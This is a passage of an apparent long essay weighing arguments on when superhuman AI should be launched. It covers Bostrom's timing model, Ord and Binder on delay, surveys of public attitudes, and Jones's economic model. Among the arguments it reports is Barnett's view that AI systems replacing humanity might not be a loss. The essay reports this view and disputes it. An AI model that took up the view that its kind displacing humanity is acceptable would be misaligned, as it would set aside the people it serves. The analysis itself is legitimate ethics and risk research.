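The middle row is the most realistic, although a single smooth curve is still a simplification. It lengthens the best delay from eight months to eight years and roughly halves the risk that people should accept at launch. The correction is smaller with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, because impatience then matters more than deaths. In that case, the best delay grows from 6.7 years to about 10 if the starting risk is 50%, and from zero to about two years if it is 20%.

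Bostrom's tables therefore understate how long people alive today should be willing to wait, and a cap of about a decade can fit his framework if the starting risk is substantial and safety research progresses steadily. The surgery analogy and the go/no-go test are unaffected because they depend only on average lifespans.

### Objections on LessWrong

Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, where readers criticized its moral starting point and what the model leaves out. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that counting quality-adjusted years misses much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes but argued that concern for family extends to parents as well as children. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk,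 which he had set aside. Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper as support for speeding up, despite its disclaimers, and Bostrom called that plausible.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that the choice of moral view determines the answer in advance and that Bostrom often states his conclusions without saying that they depend on that view. Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing the view as correct all things considered, and that philosophers routinely work out what a single theory implies. That is a fair defense of the exercise, but Habryka has a point about the wording. In the paper, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only for people who set aside future generations.

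Other readers said the model leaves out some outcomes. In it, a launch leads either to long, healthy lives or to universal death. One commenter thought the more likely failure was that a few powerful people would control the AI and everyone else would live in permanent servitude. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a separate LessWrong post that summarizes the paper, also lists the omission of outcomes worse than extinction among the paper's main weaknesses. Including them would lower the acceptable risk, since a bad launch could then be worse for people than losing their remaining years. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the acceptable risk.

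The model also leaves out other ways to live longer. A commenter complained that Bostrom works through eight scenarios for safety progress but never estimates how likely medicine is to make a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom shows only what would follow from such a breakthrough. Another commenter brought up cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died during a delay might not lose their chance at a long life. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait. He thought existing preservation methods might already be good enough, but that very few people use them, and that research on ageing had so far moved slowly. He added that if AI short of superintelligence could speed that research up, this would be one more reason to pause as late as possible.

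The exact figure of 1,400 years, which some objected was arbitrary, matters little as long as it is large. Raising it to a million years changes the acceptable risk at launch only from 18.6% to 19.2%, at 10% safety progress. But if a successful launch extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the acceptable risk would fall to 6.4%, and the best delay would be almost 20 years for a starting risk of 50% and about 11 years for a starting risk of 20%. Someone who doubts that superintelligence could end ageing should therefore want a much longer wait than Bostrom's tables suggest.

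One commenter reran Bostrom's basic model to see how the results change if people care even slightly about others, assuming they would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Remaining life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from 18.6% to about 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table grew by at least four years, so immediate launch was no longer the best choice in any case.

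## The case for waiting on behalf of future generations

In Bostrom's model, even a small concern for future generations lengthens the wait from eight months to 11 years. The impersonal view counts future people in full, and there could be so many of them that their interests outweigh those of everyone now alive. That would delay the best launch date by decades.

The argument goes back to a short paper that Bostrom wrote more than twenty years before *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The earlier paper begins with an apparent reason to hurry.

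### Lives lost every second

Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that the energy of billions of stars is going unused. An advanced civilization could settle other star systems and use that energy to support enormous numbers of people living happy lives. Until it does, the energy is wasted, along with the chance to support those lives.

He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes it has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time. A century's delay would lose roughly that many lives, or more than ten trillion every second, which is over a thousand times the number of people alive today.

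This estimate is cautious, and the loss would be larger if computers could run human minds. Bostrom thinks the resources around one star could supply 10⁴² operations per second and that one mind needs at most about 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds, which raises the loss to about 10²⁹ lives per second. Both estimates of the loss are very rough, but his argument depends only on their being huge.

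Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce, so given this loss, it seems they should put speed above all else. Bringing settlement forward by one second would create more good lives than almost any charity could save, and a cap on AI would therefore look disastrous.

Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years and any realistic delay is tiny by comparison. If settlement could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would cost 1% of its value. Adding one percentage point to the chance of extinction would cost just as much. He therefore writes that cutting existential risk by one point is worth a delay of over ten million years. By existential risk he means the danger that something will wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. For utilitarians, he makes reducing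 this risk "priority number one, two, three and four". (Later writers often use his title for what extinction would lose, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes, although he meant the cost of delay.)

### What a year of delay loses

Delay also puts galaxies permanently out of reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal sent from Earth today can never reach a galaxy more than 16.5 billion light years away. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that about 20 billion galaxies lie within this limit and that roughly three of them slip beyond it each year. A year's delay therefore forfeits a vast number of stars, but only about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach.

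The loss stays small for a very long time. Waiting ten million years before setting out would lose about one in 500 of the galaxies we could now reach. Waiting a billion years would lose about a fifth, and ten billion years about four fifths. These proportions are much the same for spacecraft far slower than light. They assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the leading theory predicts. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by one part in five billion. He had already rejected a "grand strategy of haste" for this reason in *The precipice* (2020).

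Barnett opposes a five-year delay that would reduce risk by 0.001 percentage points, but on the impersonal view, Ord's figure supports it. The delay would lose a billionth of the reachable universe, while the reduction in risk would be worth a hundred-thousandth of humanity's whole future, which is about ten thousand times as much.

Besides losing galaxies, a delay makes people wait for better lives. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the value of human life at each moment as a curve, and the area under it is the total value of the future. Bringing all progress forward by one year shifts the curve one year to the left. The value gained depends on why humanity eventually ends.

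If the end comes on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out, humanity skips a year at today's level and gets an extra year at the final level:

gain = (value per year at the end − value per year now) × 1 year

If progress itself causes humanity's end, perhaps through an invention that destroys everyone, then advancing progress by a year also brings the end a year sooner. Humanity loses a year at today's level and gets nothing in return. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving.

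If humanity's end comes at a fixed date, a ten-year delay in progress means humanity loses ten years at its final level and gains ten at today's. If progress itself brings on the end, the delay gives humanity ten more years. Neither effect depends on how long the future lasts, but the benefit of avoiding extinction grows with every additional year that humanity could survive. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of the entire future by 1.25%. If humanity could last a million years, mostly at a high level, losing one year of progress would matter about as much as a one-in-a-million drop in the chance of survival.

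Ord calculates the effect of shifting all kinds of progress earlier or later together. A cap would delay AI while biotechnology and weapons research continued, and he thinks such changes in the balance between technologies could matter more than the delay itself.

### A launch date for the impersonal view

Bostrom and Ord show that a long delay can be worthwhile, but their figures do not determine when to stop waiting. Binder's 2021 model calculates the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of reaching a long and good future.

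Let h be the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity before the launch. The starting risk p₀ and the rate of safety progress r are the same as in Bostrom's model. Humanity succeeds if it survives until the launch and the launch goes well. The chance of both is

S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

Write p for the risk that remains at time t, which is p₀e^(−rt). Another year of waiting exposes humanity to the danger h, which matters only if the launch would have gone well. It also removes a share r of the remaining risk. The best date comes when the two effects balance:

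h × (1 − p) = r × p

Solving for p gives the rule, and solving for t gives the wait:

p = h ÷ (h + r)

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(h + r) ÷ h]

Suppose h is 0.1% and safety improves by 10% a year, so r is about 0.105. It is then best to launch when the remaining risk falls to 0.001 ÷ 0.106, or about 0.9%, which takes about 38 years from a starting risk of 50%. From the same starting risk, Bostrom's model for people alive today gave a wait of only 9.4 years and a launch at 18.6% risk. That wait is shorter because the model counts ordinary deaths, which do not threaten humanity's survival.

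Under this rule, waiting too long lowers the chance of a good future only slowly. Launching immediately gives humanity a 50% chance, and launching after 38 years gives it about 95%. The chance is still 90% after 100 years. After 200 years it falls to 82%, which is the same as for a launch after ten years. Someone unsure of the best date should therefore prefer to err on the late side, as long as h is that small.

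The next table shows how the best wait depends on h and on safety progress, again from a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly extinction risk from other causes | Safety improves 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 391 years | 108 years | 59 years |
| 0.1% | 170 years | 64 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 3 months | 22 years | 17 years |

All of these waits are far shorter than ten million years. Bostrom's figure is the longest delay that a one-percentage-point reduction in risk could justify, and waiting stops being useful long before that if research keeps reducing the risk. Even if nothing else threatened humanity, and the only loss from waiting was galaxies moving out of reach, the best wait at 10% progress would be about 184 years.

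Binder's model also rules out waiting forever. If the annual extinction risk, h, stays at 0.1%, humanity has only a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years, and extinction is certain in the long run. Any launch with some chance of success would eventually be better than continuing to wait. The impersonal view can therefore support a cap that lasts for generations, but a permanent cap could deprive humanity of nearly everything the cap was meant to protect.

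### Dangers that build up during the wait

Much depends on whether 0.1% is a reasonable value for h. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, starts from Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, which give nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. Adding natural disasters and natural pandemics brings the total to around 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research removes about one percentage point of AI risk, roughly 300 times that annual total. If these non-AI risks were the only ones, Binder's rule would call for waiting about 70 years at 10% progress.

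But new technologies seem much more dangerous than the familiar threats. Ord's estimates for this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen, and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks. Together they come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is a little under 0.1% a year, so the value in the example is plausible. It could be too low for the coming decades, since Bostrom expects the danger from technologies other than AI to grow.

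One argument for building superhuman AI before other dangerous inventions, such as engineered pathogens, is that an aligned system could guide humanity safely through their arrival. If those inventions came first, humanity would have to survive them without its help and then face the risk from AI as well. McAleese points out that hurrying leaves less time for alignment research and could add more risk than it avoids. He would prefer to slow the other dangerous technologies too, although he admits that this would take a lot of coordination.

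His estimate of one percentage point a year is also doubtful over a long wait, because reducing the risk from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. Binder allows for this by assuming that each year of research removes a constant percentage of the remaining risk. At 10% a year, starting from 50%, the first year removes five percentage points and the thirtieth only about a quarter of a point. Eventually the other dangers outweigh the benefit of another year of research.

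*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) challenges the idea that slowing technology makes humanity safer. It builds on the astronomer Carl Sagan's suggestion that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet able to prevent it. In the paper's simplest model, the danger in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk is then the danger at each level of technology multiplied by the time humanity spends there, added up across levels. Faster progress shortens the time at every level, so it lowers the total risk if technology eventually becomes safe. If technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and going faster does not change the long-run risk.

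*Existential Risk and Growth* adds a reason to expect that safety will come. As people grow richer, more consumption adds less to their lives, while survival becomes more valuable, so they spend more on protection. The danger first rises and then falls. In one example, the yearly danger is 0.1% today and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. According to the paper's 2025 version, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high.

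This is a good argument against stopping technology in general, but it applies less well to the launch of superhuman AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the danger of having a technology from the danger of introducing it, and they find that faster progress may raise or lower the second. Launching superhuman AI mostly poses the second kind of danger. Waiting reduces that danger if research makes a launch safer in the meantime, and makes no difference to it if the odds stay the same. Their models also treat bans on risky processes as one way for a society to make itself safer, so a cap could be one of the protections they expect richer societies to adopt. They say explicitly that their results are not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies.

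The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the time of perils will end. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he considers the argument from wealth the best available argument that it will. But he objects that in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version the danger comes from consumption, when technology is the more plausible source. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model avoids this problem, because in it technology makes the world more dangerous unless people pay for protection.

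### Would AI successors be a loss?

In Binder's model, a failed launch destroys everything of value. Barnett disputes this. He argues that an asteroid that killed all complex life would leave nobody to settle the galaxy, but an AI that replaced humanity could carry on with science, settlement and perhaps happy lives of its own. He thinks a utilitarian has no reason to care whether the minds that fill the universe are human. He says the usual argument for delay depends on a preference for the human species that its supporters rarely admit to. He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people who died, but that concern is about people alive today rather than future generations.

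*Astronomical Waste* gives him some support. Bostrom's larger estimate counts minds running on computers, and his definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI. By that definition, an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys most of the future's potential value.

Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could still favor delay if AI successors had no conscious experience or caused great suffering. He finds little evidence for either and thinks their future might as easily be better than ours as worse. Critics answer that AI systems would probably not care about the things that make human lives good. McAleese's reason is that only a tiny share of possible goals would lead to a good outcome, so a system whose goals nobody chose is unlikely to have one of them.

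The comparison is also flawed because a successful launch would not leave the universe to biological humans alone. People working with an aligned superintelligence could create artificial minds too, and take care that those minds were conscious and happy. A misaligned system might do the same, but only by luck or because doing so served some other goal.

Binder's rule can show how good the successors' future would have to be. Let s be its value as a share of the value of a successful launch. A failed launch then loses only 1 − s of the future, and the acceptable risk becomes

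p = h ÷ [(1 − s) × (h + r)]

In the example with a 38-year wait, the best wait falls to 31 years if the successors are worth half as much as a success, and to about 16 years if they are worth 90% as much. Waiting stops being worthwhile only if they are worth more than 98% as much. Barnett's objection therefore defeats the argument for waiting only if an unplanned future would be almost as good, on average, as one that people had tried to make good. His view that the uncertainty is evenly balanced would imply this, but not knowing how two futures compare is a weak reason to treat them as equal.

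### Uncertainty and discounting

Barnett's doubts about forecasting the distant future are reasonable for most policies, whose effects fade or become impossible to trace. Ord thinks extinction is an exception because it could happen in our own time, people could prevent it, and it would be permanent. Someone who wants to prevent it doesn't need to forecast what people will be doing in a million years. They do have to assume that those people's lives would be good on the whole, which Bostrom considers a modest assumption because most people think lives today are worth living.

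The length of the future is harder to take for granted. If humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction every year forever, it will last only another thousand years on average. Preventing one percentage point of risk now would then save about ten years of human history instead of ten million. Thorstad doubts the time of perils, and according to the summary of his argument, a high continuing risk makes future centuries count for less, and preventing extinction has overwhelming value only if most of the danger eventually goes away. Binder's rule is less vulnerable to this objection because it requires only that the time after a good launch be worth much more than the years of waiting, which could be true of a thousand very good years.

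Discounting has a larger effect. At a discount rate of 1% a year, each year of delay lowers the value of everything after the launch by 1%, so reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about one year. In Binder's model, the discount rate is added to h, as long as life before the launch counts for little compared with life after it. The 38-year wait falls to 16 years at a rate of 1% and to between seven and eight years at 3%. Bostrom writes in *Astronomical Waste* that his conclusion can hold under some discounting, but it does not hold at the rates economists commonly use.

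Ord argues that the usual reasons for those discount rates do not apply here. Economists discount money partly because people can invest it and partly because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. Neither is a reason to value a happy year less because it comes later. Economists also discount for the risk that nobody will be around to benefit, but h already accounts for that. The only remaining reason is a preference for having good things sooner, but Ord cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when a benefit arrived if it went to someone else. Discounting could settle the question in favor of an early launch, but there is little justification for applying it to other people's lives.

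### What anyone owes to possible people

The last objection rejects the impersonal view. A person who never exists does not miss being alive, so perhaps nobody has a duty to create that person. Bostrom considered this person-affecting view in *Astronomical Waste*. Under it, he wrote, extinction is bad only because it makes past or present lives worse. It would cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people then alive. He called that a large disaster, but roughly on the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outrank everything else.

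Bostrom added that some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the resources of other stars, if researchers learned to stop ageing in time. He thought forecasts of technology were too unreliable for anyone to put the chance below about 1%. The benefit to those people could be so large that even a small chance of it would matter a great deal. Someone with a person-affecting view would then want humanity to survive and also want to live to see the benefits. Bostrom concluded that such a person should put more emphasis on speed and weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. His 2026 model quantifies that tradeoff.

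The person-affecting view excludes even people who seem certain to be born. Any major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations a world with a cap and a world without one would contain entirely different people. Bostrom notes that our choices would then make almost no future people better or worse off, because each would exist in only one of the two worlds. The main exception is children already conceived.

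Many people find this hard to accept, because it implies that a policy could leave everyone miserable in two hundred years without wronging any of them, as long as their lives were still worth living and different people would otherwise have been born. That is a reason to give future people some weight, and there could be so many of them that even a tiny weight would be enough for their interests to prevail. If a possible life counted for only a billionth as much as an actual one, the 10²³ people in Bostrom's cautious estimate would still outweigh everyone alive today by more than ten thousand to one.

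But a result that lopsided can also make the method look suspect. Few people believe that such a faint concern for possible people should override the interests of eight billion real ones, and some will conclude that moral weights do not add up this way. Anyone who gives possible people no weight can ignore these numbers, however large, and would need a different reason to wait.

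## The case for waiting on behalf of people alive today

People who give no weight to future generations can still favor a cap, since a failed launch would kill them and their families. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) now considers arguments about future lives "an impractical detour". He asks why anyone would argue about people a million years from now when AI threatens to kill everyone by 2030.

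### Deaths that a launch would not prevent

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that delay causes no additional deaths, because superintelligence would kill the same people anyway. They add that someone who turns down a launch today can still support a safer one later, so the choice is not "now or never".

Taken literally, the first claim is true only if catastrophe is certain, because at any lower probability an early launch would save some people on average. The table is based on 62 million deaths a year and the assumption that a successful launch would prevent them all. It compares launching now with launching after ten years of safety work that cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. The last column gives the break-even chance of surviving those ten years. A person whose chance is higher than that is more likely to live to see a successful launch if the launch is delayed.

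| Chance that a launch today kills everyone | Expected deaths from each year of delay | Risk after ten years | Chance of surviving the wait that makes waiting better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.6 million | 35% | 2% |
| 95% | 3 million | 33% | 7% |
| 50% | 31 million | 17% | 61% |
| 20% | 50 million | 7% | 86% |
| 10% | 56 million | 3% | 93% |

If the probability that superhuman AI kills everyone is 10%, delay still causes nine tenths of the deaths usually attributed to it. At 20%, it causes four fifths of them, and the share falls below a tenth only when the probability exceeds 90%. The claim that delay causes no deaths therefore works only for people nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares.

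The second claim holds up better. Slightly more than 90% of people alive today will probably survive the next ten years, so a ten-year wait is worthwhile for the average person at a 20% risk, though not quite at 10%, provided safety research progresses that fast.

Most AI researchers give lower numbers than Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The question covered outcomes that people might survive, and it didn't specify a launch with present methods, so these answers are only a rough guide to which part of the table applies.

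Yudkowsky and Soares also think that sick and dying people would have better odds if humanity held back. Gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI could save some of them, and brain preservation might save others. But if a successful launch would certainly cure a dying patient, these alternatives must offer that patient more than a 5% chance of survival when the launch has a 95% chance of failing, and more than 80% when it has a 20% chance of failing. Ordinary medicine won't give people with months to live odds as high as 80%, so at the lower risks the argument depends almost entirely on brain preservation.

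Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable of making people immortal could almost surely restore someone from a properly preserved brain. Nobody has yet been restored this way, and many people don't want to be preserved. The LessWrong post *my hobby running deranged surveys* reports a poll of Americans in which only 27% favored preservation and 46% opposed it, even if doctors could revive them a few decades later.

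### Would people take the gamble?

Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a small risk. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump his car over an opening drawbridge with a family in the back seat. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

Five minutes is a trivial gain, though, and superhuman AI might offer centuries. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström makes a closer comparison by imagining an average person being asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects the person to react with disbelief that anyone would ask, rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. One reader of his blog replied that a 1% risk would be well worth it and that 20% deserved serious thought. Häggström admitted that his evidence was anecdotal.

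The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still go ahead with AI, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving 35 releases.

A commenter on LessWrong tested the idea that people care only about life expectancy. Bostrom's go/no-go test treats a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% very long lives. The commenter expected nearly everyone to find the second launch horrifying. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should consider the first worse, because the second leaves people to carry on. Bostrom replied that the test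 identifies only which launches raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the second launch leaves people with very unequal fates. These answers are reasonable, but they all rely on considerations other than life expectancy.

Emma Pierson, a professor who works on AI, hopes that the next models will disappoint, even though she has more to gain from a cancer cure than most people. In her June 2026 essay in The Atlantic, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she writes that she carries a mutation that gives her a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by 40. She was 35 when she wrote it, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. Amodei, who expects AI to bring enormous medical progress, was once her mentor.

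One of her reasons is that she does not expect AI to cure cancer soon. Cancer researchers have limited data, and they can't run experiments on patients at the speed of a computer. She also thinks that doctors and scientists have yet to make full use of the AI they already have, which is a reason to think patients would lose less under a cap than its opponents fear. Her other reason is that AI will affect much more than medicine, and institutions are not ready for it. She writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result.

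Her essay is good evidence that a person at high risk can prefer to wait. But it is weaker evidence about the gamble itself, because she isn't giving up a cure she believes is near. A patient who shared Amodei's forecast, or whose cancer had already spread, might choose differently.

Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, argues that people fear losing agency and purpose, and that cures would not reassure them. If so, many people would want to slow AI down even if they were sure it would make them live longer.

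### Consent to the launch

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a dangerous operation. Häggström concludes that this rule does not fit AI companies, because giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban on any project that affects many people, and most technological progress would stop. Anything weaker does not deserve to be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", a phrase he quotes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson.

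He asks for collective consent instead. Countries would need elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström sets the minimum at "a solid majority of the world's population". He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, an omission he finds shockingly elitist.

On LessWrong, Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint, that a utilitarian planner seemed to be deciding on the surgery in place of the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient makes the final decision in his analogy, but that someone can still work out the tradeoffs to inform it. He said the same holds for AI, whoever ought to decide. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is far from ideally legitimate, so people have to consider how they would like to nudge it.

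None of this answers Häggström's demand. Expecting an illegitimate decision is no reason to stop asking for a legitimate one.

Bostrom and Oliver Habryka also disagreed about how much living people care what happens after their deaths. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones, whom they often leave with large debts. Habryka asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He was confident that almost all of them would call it a catastrophe, although nobody's life would be shorter. Both can be right, because a person can care little about most effects on later generations and still want humanity to continue.

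Requiring consent can also count against a cap. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to endanger their families and countrymen for a possible cure. Nobody has asked them whether they want to wait either, and a cap would make that decision for them. Voters who regret a cap can lift it, whereas nobody can reverse a launch that has killed everyone, but lifting the cap would not help patients who died before the vote.

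### Who gains from speed

Even if everyone cared only about living longer, they would disagree about when to launch. Bostrom notes that old and sick people may not live to see a later launch, whereas young and healthy people have time to wait. Poor or miserable people also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. All these groups should prefer an earlier date than people who are safe and comfortable would.

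The size of the disagreement is easy to calculate by putting one person's own death rate into Bostrom's timing formula. If safety improves by 10% a year, the results are:

| Person's current yearly death rate | Launch risk at which that person should stop waiting |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 20% | 65% |

A healthy 20-year-old with a death rate of 0.07% should keep waiting as long as the risk of launching is falling, because in Bostrom's model even a successful launch would not lower that rate. A launch date that suits the average person is therefore too early for the young and too late for many of the old.

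These figures assume that treatments arrive immediately. If they took five years, a patient with a 50% chance of dying each year would have only a 3% chance of living to receive them. Speed would then save few of the people with the most urgent reason to want it, and would mostly benefit people who were old or moderately ill.

Bostrom describes people's interests here and warns that their stated preferences may differ. For example, a grandmother may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, or because she thinks AI is more dangerous than he does.

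Many ethicists hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view makes the best delay shorter, because the old, the sick and the poor would count for more. Suppose that nine people in ten have a yearly death rate of 0.5% and the tenth has a rate of 5%. If everyone counts equally and safety work cuts the risk from launching by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to 7.7%. If the tenth person counts double, the best time comes about three years earlier, when the risk is 10.5%.

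Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. Poor countries have younger populations, but according to Bostrom this only narrows the gap in average remaining years, so their people still have fewer years left in which to wait.

Giving priority to the worse off also requires deciding whether having already lived a long time makes someone better off. Bostrom thinks it does not. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have the stronger claim to it. Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, he expects people now around 80 to have the shortest, because they have outlived fewer dangers than centenarians and will see less medical progress than children. This comparison again favors an earlier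 launch.

The "full cup" view, as he calls it, leads to the opposite result. On this view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little, just as a full cup can hold no more water. Most of the centuries that superintelligence might add would then be worth almost nothing, while young people could lose the decades that matter most.

The full-cup view greatly lowers the acceptable risk. Suppose a 20-year-old can expect to live 46 of the 50 years until seventy, and superintelligence would raise that to 49. If years after seventy count for nothing, launching now is better than never launching only when the risk is below about 6%, compared with 97% in Bostrom's go/no-go test. If superintelligence also made life twice as good, the limit would be 53%, so someone who holds this view might still accept a large risk for a better life.

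Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a 1998 study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues, who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a year of life they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. Family members and others who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live, and patients still alive a year later would give up even less. This is strong evidence that life after 80 is worth a lot to the people living it. But the patients were valuing months, so their answers are weak evidence of what a ninth century of life would be worth.

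### Measuring what people would risk

No published survey seems to have measured how people weigh a risk of human extinction against cures or a longer life. The closest results cover either the risk or the benefits alone.

For *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a polling service asked Americans whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds at any time. Of those who answered, 66% said yes, 14% said no and 20% were unsure. Telling people to assume that overpopulation and inequality had been solved hardly changed the answers. Fewer people supported making longer healthy life a top priority for humanity, with 35% in favor and 35% against. In the same series, only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea.

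Someone could want to live forever and oppose superintelligence without contradiction, because the risk seems too high or the promised cures seem unlikely. The poll doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Only a few hundred paid online respondents answered each question, and in other surveys people were less enthusiastic about long lives when the wording did not promise good health.

In the Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert describes psychological research he did with Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber. They first found that most people consider human extinction very bad and want governments to spend money on preventing it. They then tested a prediction by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He thought the step from near-extinction to extinction was worse than the step from peace to near-extinction, but expected most people to disagree. When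 the researchers put the question plainly, people did not treat extinction as uniquely bad. This suggests that they fear extinction mostly because of the people it would kill, which is the fear behind the arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares and of Häggström.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, comes closer to a real trade-off. Respondents see two proposed AI regulations side by side and choose the one they prefer. The purpose of each proposal varies at random between protecting people from AI harms and strengthening innovation. Researchers could use the same method with launch dates, risks and lifespans in place of these general aims.

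Health economists use a question called the standard gamble, which could be adapted for a survey on AI. They ask a patient to choose between staying in poor health and taking a treatment that will either cure or kill them, and vary the odds until the patient has no preference. The AI survey could ask what risk of death people would accept for 1,000 healthy years, first if only they would die and then if everyone would. Any difference between the two answers would measure how much they care about other people and the survival of humanity. The survey could also ask people to choose between launching superhuman AI now at a 20% risk and launching it in ten years at a 7% risk.

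The sample would have to include old and seriously ill people, and extend well beyond the United States to test Häggström's claim about a worldwide majority. Researchers should also ask again after participants had heard from experts on both sides, because first answers to such a strange question may not last. If most people still refused a 1% risk to everyone, Häggström would be right about them. If they accepted a risk near 20%, Bostrom's model would describe their wishes better than his critics believe.

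## How economists weigh growth against extinction risk

No survey shows what risk of extinction people would accept, so economists estimate it indirectly. They start with what people pay to avoid small risks of dying, then work out how much extra income or lifespan would compensate for a larger risk.

Economists' basic measure is the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. A statistical life is then worth $10 million, roughly what US agencies assume when they write safety rules. In *Behind Every Number is a Person*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) applies this measure to airbags. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on them and save some 5,000 lives, worth $50 billion.

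Some of the evidence comes from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, but people dispute what that pay means. One commenter on the blog post *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) accepted that risky work pays more but doubted that the difference shows how workers value their lives. Another pointed out that critics question how freely people choose their jobs.

### Jones's model of how long to run AI

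In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who can switch on an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual US rate. Each year it runs, the AI also has a small chance of killing everyone. The planner chooses when to switch it off, and if humanity survives, people keep the income they have reached. To simplify the mathematics, Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as happening at once.

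Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly extinction risk and T the number of years the AI runs. If consumption per person is 1 today, it grows to e^(gT), and humanity has a chance e^(−δT) of surviving. The planner chooses T to maximize

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

Here u(c) is how good a year of life is for someone who consumes c, and being dead counts as zero. Jones uses a standard formula for it:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

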